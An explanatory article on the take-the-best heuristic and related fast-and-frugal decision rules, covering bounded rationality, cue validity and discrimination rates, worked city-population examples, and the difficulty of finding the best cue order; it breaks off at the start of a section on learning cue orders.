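# Take-the-best and fast-and-frugal heuristics: what makes a simple decision rule the best one

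## What problem were fast-and-frugal heuristics meant to solve?

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are short, explicit rules for making judgments and choices from little information. The best known, take-the-best, is a rule for choosing between two options. A person using it considers pieces of evidence one at a time, starting with the most reliable, stops at the first piece on which the options differ, and decides by that piece alone. Take-the-best comes from a psychology research program that Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd led at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. They claimed that such rules can match, and in some settings beat, methods that use far more information. This claim bears on an old question in the theory of rationality, whether good reasoning has to use everything the reasoner knows.

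The standard example, from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), is the question of whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who has never learned the two figures can still make a decent guess from other things she knows. The unknown quantity, here population, is called the criterion. A cue is a known feature that points, with some error, to a higher or lower value on the criterion, such as having a football team in the top league. Among all pairs of large German cities in which only one city has such a team, the city with the team is larger in 87%, and that share is the cue's validity. The figure holds only for the set of cities counted, called the reference class, which in this case was the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. A reference class together with its criterion values, its cues and the relations among them is called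 an environment.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues to a German city's population, and Hamburg and Cologne match on seven of them. Both have a top-league team, a university, a stop on the Intercity rail line and a past as an exposition site. Neither is the national capital, and neither is in the former East Germany or the industrial belt. The other two cues conflict. Hamburg is a state capital, which suggests it is larger, but Cologne has a one-letter licence plate code, which is usually a sign of a bigger city. In their data, Hamburg had 1,652,363 people and Cologne had 953,551, so the licence plate cue is misleading, but the person guessing can't know that. She can weigh the two cues against each other, look for more facts, or rely on one cue and ignore the other.

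A method's accuracy on such questions depends on which ones are used to test it. Suppose a statistician adjusts the weights of the nine cues until they give as many right answers as possible for 40 of the cities. Accuracy on those 40 measures fit, while accuracy on the other 43, which played no part in the adjustment, measures generalisation. More cues and more adjustable weights usually improve the fit, but Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, stress that they need not improve generalisation, because part of what looks like a pattern in the first 40 cities is due to chance.

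### Two views with one norm

Gigerenzer and Goldstein contrast their proposal with two established views of how people make inferences like this one. The older view, which they trace from Pierre-Simon Laplace through George Boole to Jean Piaget, holds that the laws of human inference are the laws of probability and statistics. In 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every being, and so would be certain of everything past and future. Later versions gave up the certainty but kept much of this ideal. In these versions, a good reasoner gathers all the relevant facts, weights each one, and combines them into a single estimate. The usual models are Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which all the cues together best predict the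 criterion.

The second view came out of the heuristics-and-biases program, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman launched in the early 1970s. Their experiments found that people's judgments systematically depart from the laws of probability. To explain this, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people use mental shortcuts, judging by what seems typical, by what comes easily to mind, or by whatever figure they met first. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued that this view shares a norm with the older one, despite seeming to be its opposite, because researchers in the program still count a judgment as an error when it departs from probability theory. The two views disagree about whether people can meet that norm.

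Neither view helps much with Hamburg and Cologne. Most experiments on both sides had given people two hypotheses, one piece of evidence, and all the necessary numbers. Outside the laboratory, there are many cues, they overlap, and the calculations soon become too hard to do unaided. The first view therefore implies that people do very complex calculations in their heads, while the second implies that they should be unable to cope.

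The 1996 account was written by one side of the dispute, and it overstates the difference between them a little. Todd and Gigerenzer grant that Tversky and Kahneman repeatedly said heuristics sometimes succeed. The real difference is that researchers on biases tended to collect cases in which a shortcut fails, while the Berlin group wanted to know in which settings a shortcut works. Studying those settings can change the verdict on a supposed bias. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, give the example of overconfidence, people's tendency to be surer of their answers than their accuracy warrants. In 1991 Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting drew their quiz questions at random from an environment, instead of selecting them as earlier researchers had, and the overconfidence disappeared. A later review of more than a hundred studies, by Peter Juslin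 and colleagues, supported their result. The result applies to overconfidence and a related effect of question difficulty, and it doesn't explain away the other biases on a longer list.

Hardly anyone had checked how simple rules perform. In a book on decisions with several objectives, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a procedure they had seen people use, which compares the options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if there is a tie. They called it "naively simple" and expected it to fail most tests of reasonableness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein observed that the book reported no such test, and they proposed to run one.

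### Simon's bounded rationality

Their alternative to both views goes back to Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for work on how organisations make decisions. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from the textbook "economic man", who knows his circumstances, has stable preferences, and can calculate which action best satisfies them. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a kind of rationality, known as bounded rationality, that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

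Simon's example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. He called such a threshold an aspiration level, and later named the method satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, so he may have to decide on $16,000 without knowing whether someone will later offer $25,000. The aspiration level rises if satisfactory offers come easily and falls if they don't, so the seller is unlikely to wait forever.

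In an appendix, Simon worked out how the seller could do better by calculating. If there is some last day on which the house will certainly sell, the seller can work backwards from it, setting each day's acceptance price equal to what the house can be expected to fetch if it does not sell that day. The mathematics is manageable, but the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of how likely every offer is on every later day. A seller without that knowledge can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without using any probabilities. Simon thought this was the sort of rationality that people can manage and find good enough.

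Simon tried looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one in two chess positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10<sup>24</sup> sequences, but he had to examine fewer than a hundred. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) argued that anyone who builds a decision method must either simplify the world until the optimum is computable or give up the optimum and keep more of the world in the model. The first approach gives a solution that is optimal only in the simplified world.

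Simon insisted that the decision maker's limits were only half of the matter. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's computing capacities as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying one blade. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he illustrated the environment's role with an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but its complexity comes from the beach. The ant deals with each obstacle as it meets it, and another small creature heading for the same spot might well trace a similar path.

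Simon's idea of bounded rationality concerned both the limits of the mind and the structure of the environment, but most readers took up only one of the two. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) distinguish three uses of the term. Many economists take it to mean optimisation under constraints, in which people search until further search is no longer worthwhile. Simon rejected this reading. Many psychologists take it to mean a list of human errors, and Simon's early writing gave them some support, since in 1947 he described behaviour in terms of the irrational elements that bound the area of rationality. Todd and Gigerenzer defend a third reading, which they call ecological rationality, in which a rule is rational to the degree that it suits the environment where someone uses it.

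### Rules exact enough to fail

Simon's idea was suggestive but loose, and he admitted that many things could fit into it. In their 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, Gigerenzer, Todd and their colleagues in the ABC Research Group (for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition) presented a research program that tried to make it exact. Each heuristic had to be an algorithm that a computer could run. Simon had provided a precedent in letters that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, where he maintained that programs which simulate human thought are psychological theories in the full sense. A one-word label such as "availability" can explain almost any result after the event, whereas an algorithm gives a definite answer for Hamburg and Cologne, which can be wrong.

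Every heuristic in the program has three building blocks. A search rule fixes where to look next, a stopping rule fixes when to stop looking, and a decision rule turns what the search has found into a choice. Todd and Gigerenzer open their précis with a medical case in which all three are easy to see. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues had built a decision tree for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk:

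- If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high and the questions end.
- Otherwise the doctor asks about age, and a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk.
- For an older patient one question remains, whether the heart shows sinus tachycardia (an abnormally fast but regular beat). If it does the risk is high, and if not it is low.

The order of the questions is the search rule. The doctor stops as soon as an answer settles the class, and classifies the patient by that answer alone. It doesn't matter how far past 62.5 a patient's age is, and a reassuring age cannot make up for low blood pressure. Even so, the tree classified patients more accurately than some standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. It only partly fits the program's aim, though, because the group also wanted rules that take little computation to build, and constructing such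 a tree can take a lot even when using it takes none.

The tree also shows what "fast" and "frugal" mean. A rule is fast if it involves little computation, and frugal if it looks up only a little of the available information. The two usually go together, but someone who calculates at each step whether another cue is worth looking up may look up very few cues and still do a lot of arithmetic. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Goldstein had not yet separated the two, and measured a rule's speed by how many cue values it retrieved, which is frugality under the later definitions.

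Since the blocks are separate, changing one of them gives a new heuristic. Two other heuristics keep take-the-best's stopping and decision rules but search for cues differently. Take the Last begins with the cue that settled the previous question, and the Minimalist picks cues at random. One heuristic can also be part of another. A person who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger, and this recognition heuristic can be the first step of a longer rule. Todd and Gigerenzer call the collection of heuristics the adaptive toolbox. They contrast it with Leibniz's dream of one logical calculus for all reasoning, and compare using it to the way a mechanic picks a particular wrench or gauge instead of hitting everything with a large hammer. They expect creative work, such as inventing scientific theories, to lie outside the toolbox.

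The research plan was to design a candidate heuristic, work out mathematically which environments suit it, measure how well it performs in real ones, and find out by experiment whether people or other animals use it. The last two steps are independent, since a rule might work very well on German cities even if nobody has ever used it. Real environments mattered because they can provide correct answers, such as city populations, against which a heuristic can prove more accurate than a complex rule. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had already compared simple and complex strategies in the early 1990s, but for preferences, such as choices between gambles, which have no correct answer. They scored each strategy by its agreement with the weighted additive rule, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, so no heuristic could beat that rule.

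### What remained open in 2000

Two of the questions that Todd and Gigerenzer listed as open in 2000 matter most for any claim that a rule is the best one. They are how to measure performance, and whether consistency with logic and probability should count at all alongside success in the world. The group had scored its heuristics on accuracy, speed and frugality, but had no settled way of combining these with each other or with what a decision is worth to the person or animal making it. It had tested generalisation only by holding back part of a fixed set of data, whereas real environments change, and new objects and cues appear. Some environments also react to the decision-maker. In a commentary published with the précis, the philosopher Colin Allen pointed out that an opponent who knows you judge a city's size by whether it has a university can keep giving you the pairs for which that cue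 fails.

The other question is how a mind with many heuristics selects one. Calculating which heuristic would work best would bring back the unlimited reasoner that the program was meant to replace. Todd and Gigerenzer's partial answer was that each heuristic suits only certain tasks, so few are candidates for any one task. They had not yet addressed how the mind chooses among those few. Thom Baguley and S. Ian Robertson, two psychologists who also commented on the précis, suspected that the choice requires a fairly rich understanding of the subject, which people must first build through slower kinds of thinking.

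## How does take-the-best choose between two options?

Take-the-best is short enough to run by hand. Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote it for someone who has to answer from memory and whose knowledge has gaps. In its basic form every cue is a yes-or-no question, and a positive value is the answer that points to a higher criterion. The person has a ranking of the cues by validity, and to name the larger of two cities she goes through five steps:

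1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses. If she has heard of both, she goes on.
2. She recalls both cities' values on the highest-ranked cue she has not yet tried.
3. She checks whether the cue discriminates, which it does when one city has a positive value and the other does not.
4. If it discriminates, she stops searching. If not, she goes back to step 2 and tries the next cue.
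5. She chooses the city with the positive value. If no cue discriminates, she guesses.

Hamburg and Cologne take a while. These are the nine cues in order of validity, with the facts about the two cities:

| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | .02 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | .91 | .25 | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | .87 | .30 | yes | yes |
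| Intercity rail stop | .78 | .38 | yes | yes |
| State capital | .77 | .30 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | .34 | no | yes |
| University | .71 | .51 | yes | yes |
| Industrial belt | .56 | .30 | no | no |
| Former East Germany | .51 | .27 | no | no |

Someone who knows all these facts finds that the first four cues don't discriminate between the two cities. The fifth does, so she correctly answers Hamburg without reaching the sixth, the misleading licence plate. If the validities of the fifth and sixth cues were swapped, she would answer Cologne.

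### Validity and discrimination rate

If a cue points to the right object in R of the pairs on which it differs, and to the wrong one in W of them, its validity is

v = R / (R + W).

In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data, 15 of the 83 cities had a top-league team and 68 did not, so in 15 × 68 = 1,020 pairs only one city had a team. A validity of 87% means that the city with the team was larger in roughly 890 of those pairs and smaller in the other 130.

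The discrimination rate is the share of all pairs on which the cue differs. If a fraction x of the N objects has a positive value and a fraction y has a negative one, there are xN × yN pairs that differ, out of N(N − 1)/2 pairs in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives

d = 2xy / (1 − 1/N).

The football cue distinguishes between the two objects in 1,020 of 3,403 pairs, a rate of .30. In the other 2,383 pairs, the search has to continue. With many objects, the highest possible rate is about one half, which occurs when half of the objects have a positive value.

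A cue can have high validity but a low discrimination rate, or the reverse. The national capital is always the larger city in a pair, because Berlin is the largest city in Germany, but this cue applies only to the 82 pairs that include Berlin. Having a university is a much weaker sign of size, but it separates about half of all pairs. Validity and discrimination rate are negatively correlated across the nine cues, so a person who starts with the most valid cue will often have to check others.

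### Gaps in knowledge

Step 3 treats an unknown value as negative. If she knows that one city has a team and doesn't know about the other, the cue discriminates and she stops. If she knows that one city has no team and doesn't know about the other, she moves on. A stricter version of the rule, from 1991, ended the search only when one value was positive and the other was known to be negative. Gigerenzer and Goldstein relaxed it because Ulrich Hoffrage had found in experiments that people tend to use the simpler test.

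The simpler test is less accurate. The 87% validity comes from pairs in which the other city definitely has no team. When she doesn't know whether the other city has a team, it might be one of the 14 others that do, and then her choice is no better than a coin flip. If her ignorance is random, she will be right about 81% of the time. The real loss of accuracy is probably smaller, because people are more likely to have heard of a team that exists.

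In return, her answers never form a cycle. For example, three cities might have these values on three cues, listed in order of validity: +, ?, − for the first city; −, +, ? for the second; and ?, −, + for the third. Under the strict test, the first city beats the second on cue 1, the second beats the third on cue 2, and the third beats the first on cue 3. No ranking by size fits those answers. Under the 1996 test, the first city beats the third on cue 1, which removes the cycle.

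Ignorance matters most in step 1, where never having heard of a city counts as evidence that it is small. This makes sense only if recognition predicts the criterion, as it does for German cities. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked 26 students at the University of Chicago which of these cities they recognised, the recognised city was the larger in about 80% of the possible comparisons with an unrecognised one. Where recognition does not predict the criterion, the person skips step 1 and starts with the cues.

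Many later versions of take-the-best leave out the recognition step. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) still lists it, but as a "step 0" used only when some of the objects are unfamiliar. Every object in the paper's tests was known, so the step was never used. Heuristica, a package of decision models for the statistical language R, has no recognition step. The omission matters when comparing results, because recognition is the source of one of the research program's odder findings, that learning about more cities can make a person's answers worse.

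### Cities a and b

Hamburg and Cologne are a poor test of how take-the-best differs from its rivals, because the two cities have equally many positive values. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used a made-up pair, a and b, to bring out the differences. The person has heard of both cities but knows only some of the facts about them:

| | Recognised | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
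| City a | + | + | ? | − | ? | ? |
| City b | + | − | + | + | − | ? |
| Validity | .8 | .9 | .8 | .7 | .6 | .51 |

With take-the-best she looks up four values, the two for recognition and the two for cue 1. Cue 1 discriminates, so she picks a.

The rival rules use the whole table and count recognition as one more cue. The simplest, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option, all with equal weight, and chooses the option with more. In the 1996 version, only positive values count, and negative and unknown values both score zero. The similar unit-weight linear model adds one point for a positive value and subtracts one for a negative value.

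Gigerenzer and Goldstein's weighted linear model is a weighted additive rule, with +1 for a positive value, −1 for a negative value, 0 for an unknown one, and the validities as weights. They also tried weighted tallying, which uses the same weights but ignores negative values. The sums come out as follows, and agree with the totals in the 1996 paper:

| Rule | City a | City b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
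| Take-the-best | + on cue 1 | − on cue 1 | a |
| Tallying | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | b |
| Weighted tallying | .8 + .9 = 1.7 | .8 + .8 + .7 = 2.3 | b |
| Unit-weight linear model | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | guess |
| Weighted linear model | .8 + .9 − .7 = 1.0 | .8 − .9 + .8 + .7 − .6 = 0.8 | a |

Five reasonable-looking rules give three different responses when applied to the same knowledge. Some of the disagreement is due only to the question marks, the unknown values. If the person knew every value, tallying and the unit-weight model would always agree, because with n cues, t of them positive, the unit-weight score is t − (n − t) = 2t − n, which increases with t.

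*Reproducing Results* (Whitmore, 2021) explains that older work calls the unit-weight model "Dawes' model", after the psychologist Robyn Dawes, and the version with validities as weights "Franklin's model", after Benjamin Franklin. Multiple regression also produces a weighted sum, but its weights account for overlap between the cues as well as how well each one predicts.

### Why later cues cannot overturn the first

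Take-the-best and the weighted linear model both pick a, but learning more about cues 2 to 5 can change only the weighted linear model's choice. Suppose the person learns that a has a negative value on cue 2. Its weighted sum drops from 1.0 to 0.2, below b's 0.8, so the weighted linear model switches to b. Take-the-best still picks a because it stops before reaching cue 2.

Take-the-best is noncompensatory, meaning that later cues cannot jointly overturn an earlier one. Weights can be noncompensatory too, if each is larger than the sum of all those after it, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. The validities in the example don't meet this condition, because cues 2 and 3 together (.8 + .7) outweigh cue 1 (.9).

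Much of economics assumes that enough of one good thing can always make up for the lack of another. Gigerenzer and Goldstein thought that people often don't reason this way, and gave the example of someone in deep financial trouble who could get out of it by killing somebody. Most people would refuse, however much money was at stake. The example shows that some human choices are noncompensatory, but the choice is a moral one, unlike using football teams as a guide to population. Whether it is sensible to ignore the later cues when comparing populations depends on how often they would have corrected a mistake.

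Rules of this kind are much older than take-the-best. They are called lexicographic rules because they work the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then, only if the first letters match, by the second. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2014), in *From Perception to Preference and on to Inference*, illustrate them with the medal table of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. China won 51 gold medals and 100 medals in all, while the United States won 36 gold medals and 110 in all. The *People's Daily* ranked countries by gold, using silver and bronze only to break ties, and put China first. *The New York Times* ranked them by total medals, which is tallying, and put the United States first. A points system from the 1908 London Games, with five points for a gold, three for a silver and one for a bronze, is a weighted additive rule. It would have put China first, by 346 points to 330.

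Luan and colleagues trace the lexicographic idea back to Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics, who held that people take care of their most basic needs before they turn to lesser ones. The procedure that Keeney and Raiffa dismissed as "naively simple" was lexicographic as well. Those earlier rules were mostly about preferences, where a person can put the attributes in whatever order she likes. Take-the-best is for questions with a right answer, so one order can be better than another, and the rule specifies ordering by validity. (There are other ways to rank cues, and some of them do better on some data.)

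### Two variants that need less knowledge

The Minimalist and Take the Last differ from take-the-best only in step 2. A person using the Minimalist picks cues at random. With Take the Last, she starts with the cue that settled the previous question. If that cue doesn't discriminate, she tries the one that discriminated the time before, and so on. On the first question she has no earlier cue to reuse, so she picks one at random. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compare this to Abraham and Edith Luchins's water-jar puzzles, in which people first try whatever method solved the last puzzle.

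The variants require less prior knowledge than take-the-best. The Minimalist and tallying require only each cue's direction, such as whether having a football team goes with a larger or smaller population. Take the Last also requires a memory of which cues recently settled a question, but a person can build that up without learning whether their answers were right. Take-the-best needs the directions and the order of the cues' validities, though not their sizes, while the weighted additive rule needs a number for every cue.

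Knowing the order of the cues takes a lot of information, because many orders are possible. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, count M! × 2<sup>M</sup> ways of setting up take-the-best with M cues, one for each combination of order and directions. With nine cues, that is about 186 million, compared with 512 for the directions alone.

Without the ranking, the Minimalist looked up slightly fewer values per question than take-the-best in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations (5.6 against 5.9 on average), because a cue picked at random is more likely to discriminate than one from the top of the ranking. Its answers can also form a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, because different cues may decide different pairs. With Take the Last, which also drops the ranking, answers depend on the order of the questions. Gigerenzer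 and Goldstein at first paired the largest city with all the others, then the second largest, and so on, and Take the Last beat every rival by about ten percentage points. The advantage vanished when they reran the whole contest with the pairs in random order.

### Cues that come in degrees

Some cues, such as unemployment, rainfall and average income, are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. There are two common ways to use them in take-the-best.

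One way to handle a numerical cue is to split it at a threshold, usually the median. Gigerenzer and colleagues did this with data on homelessness in 50 American cities. Only one of their six cues, rent control, was already yes-or-no. They converted the other five to high or low, so a city got a 1 for unemployment if its rate was above the median and a 0 otherwise. This discards a lot of detail. Los Angeles and New York had the same values for rent control, vacancy rate, temperature, unemployment and poverty, and differed only on the last cue, public housing. That cue correctly pointed to Los Angeles, which had about twice New York's rate of homelessness.

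The other way is to compare the raw numbers. This keeps the detail, but exact ties are rare, so the first cue decides almost every pair. An example that comes with heuristica uses five Chicago high schools, with drop-out rates as the criterion and the percentages of low-income students and of students with limited English as cues. No two of the schools have the same share of low-income students, so that cue decides all ten pairs. Unexpectedly, the school with fewer low-income students has the higher drop-out rate in six of the ten pairs, so the program takes a low share as the sign of a high drop-out rate and gets 60% of the pairs right. Five schools are too few to learn even a cue's direction with any confidence.

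*The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) treats the split and unsplit forms of take-the-best as separate versions, which is wise because their accuracy can differ by several percentage points.

A compromise is to compare the raw numbers but ignore differences below a threshold. Amos Tversky described a rule like this for preferences in 1969, building on Duncan Luce's work on differences too slight for people to notice. Luan and colleagues adapted it to questions with a right answer, putting all cues on a common scale and using one threshold for all of them. When that threshold is zero, the rule is the same as take-the-best with raw numbers. Peltola and colleagues' model instead learns a separate threshold for each cue.

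In the Beijing medal table, a threshold of two puts Australia (14 gold, 15 silver) ahead of Germany (16 gold, 10 silver), because a lead of two golds no longer counts. But thresholds can make the rankings circular again. If country A has 16 golds and 5 silvers, B has 14 and 10, and C has 12 and 15, then B beats A on silver and C beats B on silver, but A beats C on gold because it leads by four.

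## What makes one cue the best, and where does the ranking come from?

Ranking cues by validity puts "national capital" first for German cities, although that cue helps only with the 82 pairs that include Berlin. Someone who could look up only one fact about each city would do far better asking about football teams. Which cue is best depends on what she will do when it doesn't distinguish between the two cities.

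If she will guess, the measure to use is success, the accuracy of using one cue alone and guessing whenever it does not discriminate. A cue with validity v and discrimination rate d gives the right answer in a share v × d of all pairs. Guessing gets half of the remaining pairs right, so

success = v × d + ½(1 − d).

An equivalent form is ½ + d(v − ½), in which the second term is the cue's advantage over tossing a coin. For "national capital" the advantage is .02 × .50, or one percentage point. For the football cue it is .30 × .37, or eleven points. These are the figures for all nine cues, using the validities and discrimination rates that Gigerenzer and Goldstein published:

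| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate | Success | Rank by validity | Rank by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | .02 | .510 | 1 | 8 |
| Former exposition site | .91 | .25 | .603 | 2 | 4 |
| Top-league football team | .87 | .30 | .611 | 3 | 1 |
| Intercity rail stop | .78 | .38 | .606 | 4 | 3 |
| State capital | .77 | .30 | .581 | 5 | 6 |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | .34 | .585 | 6 | 5 |
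| University | .71 | .51 | .607 | 7 | 2 |
| Industrial belt | .56 | .30 | .518 | 8 | 7 |
| Former East Germany | .51 | .27 | .503 | 9 | 9 |

"National capital" drops from first place to eighth, and "university" climbs from seventh to second. The order at the top is fragile, though, because the four leading cues are within one percentage point of each other. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, give a discrimination rate of .284 for exposition sites in the same 83 cities, while the 1996 paper gives .25. Fourteen exposition cities would produce the higher rate, and 12 would produce the lower one. With Lee and Zhang's numbers, "exposition site" has a success of .616 and overtakes football at .613.

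According to Rakow, Hinvest and colleagues (2004), in *Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox*, ranking cues by success gives the same order as ranking them by how much information a person can expect to gain from looking them up. Lee and Zhang use another compromise between validity and discrimination rate, which Michael Lee had proposed with Ben Newell. It gives validity a weight w and discrimination rate the remaining weight, 1 − w. When w = 1, the order is the same as take-the-best's. "University" comes first when the weights are equal, and also when only discrimination rate counts. The formula doesn't specify w, so anyone using it has to decide how much validity matters relative to discrimination rate.

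### A cue's place in the queue

A person using take-the-best goes on to the next cue instead of guessing, so a cue that seldom discriminates does little harm at the top of the list. In the 1996 data, for example, Berlin had no top-league football team. If she starts with "national capital", she gets all 82 pairs that include Berlin right and goes on to the next cue for the other 3,321. If she ranks the cues by success instead, she starts with football and wrongly picks each of the 15 football cities over Berlin, and no later cue can correct those mistakes. Starting with "national capital" does take more time, since in about 98% of questions she looks up two facts that don't help.

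A cue's validity is measured across all the pairs on which the cue differs, but the third-ranked cue decides only pairs on which the first two cues tie. On those pairs it may be much better or much worse than its overall validity suggests. Conditional validity corrects for this by choosing the most valid cue, setting aside every pair it decides, and recalculating the validities of the other cues on the remaining pairs.

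Schmitt and Martignon, in *On the Accuracy of Bounded Rationality*, constructed a small case in which this makes a difference. It has three cues and four pairs, and a 1 points to a higher criterion value:

| Pair | Smaller option | Larger option | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | tie | right | wrong |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | tie |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | right | wrong | right |
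| D | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | tie | right | right |
| Validity | | | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Validity ranks the cues in the order 1, 3, 2. Pair A ties on cue 1, so cue 3 decides it and gives the wrong answer. Conditional validity ranks the remaining cues only on the pairs that cue 1 leaves undecided, A and D. Cue 2 is right on both and cue 3 on only one, so cue 2 moves to second place and all four answers come out right. Cue 2 ranked last by validity only because of its mistakes on pairs that cue 1 had already decided.

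### The most accurate order

Ranking by conditional validity still picks one cue at a time, and the best choice at one step may leave pairs that the remaining cues judge poorly. In the strictest sense, the best cue is the first one in the order that gets the most pairs right overall. A set of n cues has n! possible orders, or 362,880 for nine cues.

A computer can try every possible order. Todd and Dieckmann, in *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, report that on the German cities the orders range in accuracy from 62% to 75.8%, with an average of 70%. Validity order gets 74.2%. Only 7,421 orders, or about 2%, do better, so an order chosen at random is unlikely to beat it. The best order gets about 54 more of the 3,403 pairs right. Validity order does badly on frugality, though. It takes 4.23 cues to reach a decision, against an average of 3.34 across all orders, because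 the cues at the top of the ranking rarely discriminate.

Trying every order soon becomes impractical as the number of cues grows. Twenty cues have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, proved that deciding whether some order makes no more than a given number of mistakes on a list of pairs is NP-complete. A fast method for this problem would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. If they are right, no fast method can even guarantee an order that makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best one, or any other fixed multiple.

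Their proof of the stronger result starts from a different hard problem, which amounts to finding the smallest group of people that includes at least one member of every committee in an organisation. They turn each person into a cue and add one extra cue. For each person, there is a pair that her own cue gets wrong and the extra cue gets right. For each committee, there is a pair that its members' cues get right and the extra cue gets wrong. On each pair, all other cues tie. Placing someone's cue ahead of the extra cue therefore causes one mistake but ensures the right answer on the pairs for all her committees. The fewest mistakes any order can make equals the size of the smallest group, so anyone who could find the best order quickly could also solve the committee problem quickly.

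Schmitt and Martignon also studied a fast method that chooses, at each step, the cue that makes the fewest mistakes on the pairs still undecided. If some order makes no mistakes, this method will find one. The first cue of a perfect order makes no mistakes, so the method can always start with a faultless cue. Whichever faultless cue it chooses, the perfect order still makes no mistakes on the remaining pairs, so the same argument applies at the next step. Ranking by conditional validity also finds a perfect order if one exists, for the same reason. Ranking by plain validity can miss one, as the four pairs above show.

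When no order is perfect, the method makes at most n times as many mistakes as the best order. In one of their cases, with six cues and six pairs, it gets every pair wrong, while the best order makes two mistakes. They treat the method as a form of conditional validity, but it counts mistakes, whereas conditional validity uses the share of right answers. In the six-cue case, the cue that belongs at the top is right four times and wrong twice. The method ranks it below cues that decide only one pair and get it wrong, because each of those makes one mistake instead of two. Conditional validity would put it first.

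The theorem is about the worst possible lists of pairs, and about what happens as the number of cues grows. It doesn't show that the best order is hard to find for German cities or for the cues people use in daily life. Schmitt and Martignon found that the problem remains hard even if all the pairs agree with a single ranking of the objects, and they left open which realistic restrictions would make it easy. Their result does rule out defending take-the-best by assuming that people find the best order. A mind with limited computing power needs a rougher way of ranking cues. One way is to calculate each cue's validity separately, which takes only a little more work when the list of pairs gets a little longer.

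All of these accuracies measure fit, since the questions came from the same cities as the ranking. In predicting new cases, ranking by plain validity has proved more robust than more complex ways of setting the order. This is likely because a cue's validity draws on every pair in the sample on which the cue differs, while the conditional validity of a cue late in the list may depend on the few pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The best of 362,880 orders on one set of cities is also partly ahead by luck, so it can do worse than validity order on new cities.

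### Who does the counting?

Ranking cues by validity may take less work than finding the best order, but it still takes work. To find the validities of nine cues for 83 cities, someone has to check each cue on each of the 3,403 pairs, which makes 30,627 comparisons. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson introduced this figure into the debate in 2002, arguing that take-the-best looks simple only because the laborious part is done before the first question arrives. In their own model of judgment, which needs no ranking, people store examples and retrieve similar ones when a question comes up.

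Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008), in *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models*, added an objection about memory, arguing that take-the-best and several related heuristics are psychologically implausible. Lawrence, Thomas and Dougherty (2018), in *Long-term serial position effects in cue-based inference*, restate the central point that to have validities ready, a person would need a mental counter that automatically records how often each cue has been right. She would have to keep these records before knowing which questions she will face.

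The objection is sound, because a full account of how simple a rule is should include the work of setting it up, as Todd and Dieckmann accept. But it doesn't favour more complex rules. A weighted additive rule that uses validities as weights needs the same 30,627 comparisons. The objection favours rules that use no ranking, such as tallying and the Minimalist, which takes cues at random. Doing without a ranking lowers accuracy, however. Across 20 real-world data sets that Todd and Dieckmann cite, take-the-best predicted 71% of new pairs correctly and the Minimalist 65%. Defenders of take-the-best therefore have to explain how a person could find a good order without doing all the counting.

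### Learning the order while deciding

A person may never need to count everything to rank the cues, because she can adjust their order each time she finds out whether an answer was right. Todd and Dieckmann's example is choosing a checkout line at the supermarket. The shopper soon sees which line moved faster, and can connect the result with cues such as line length and the cashiers' ages.

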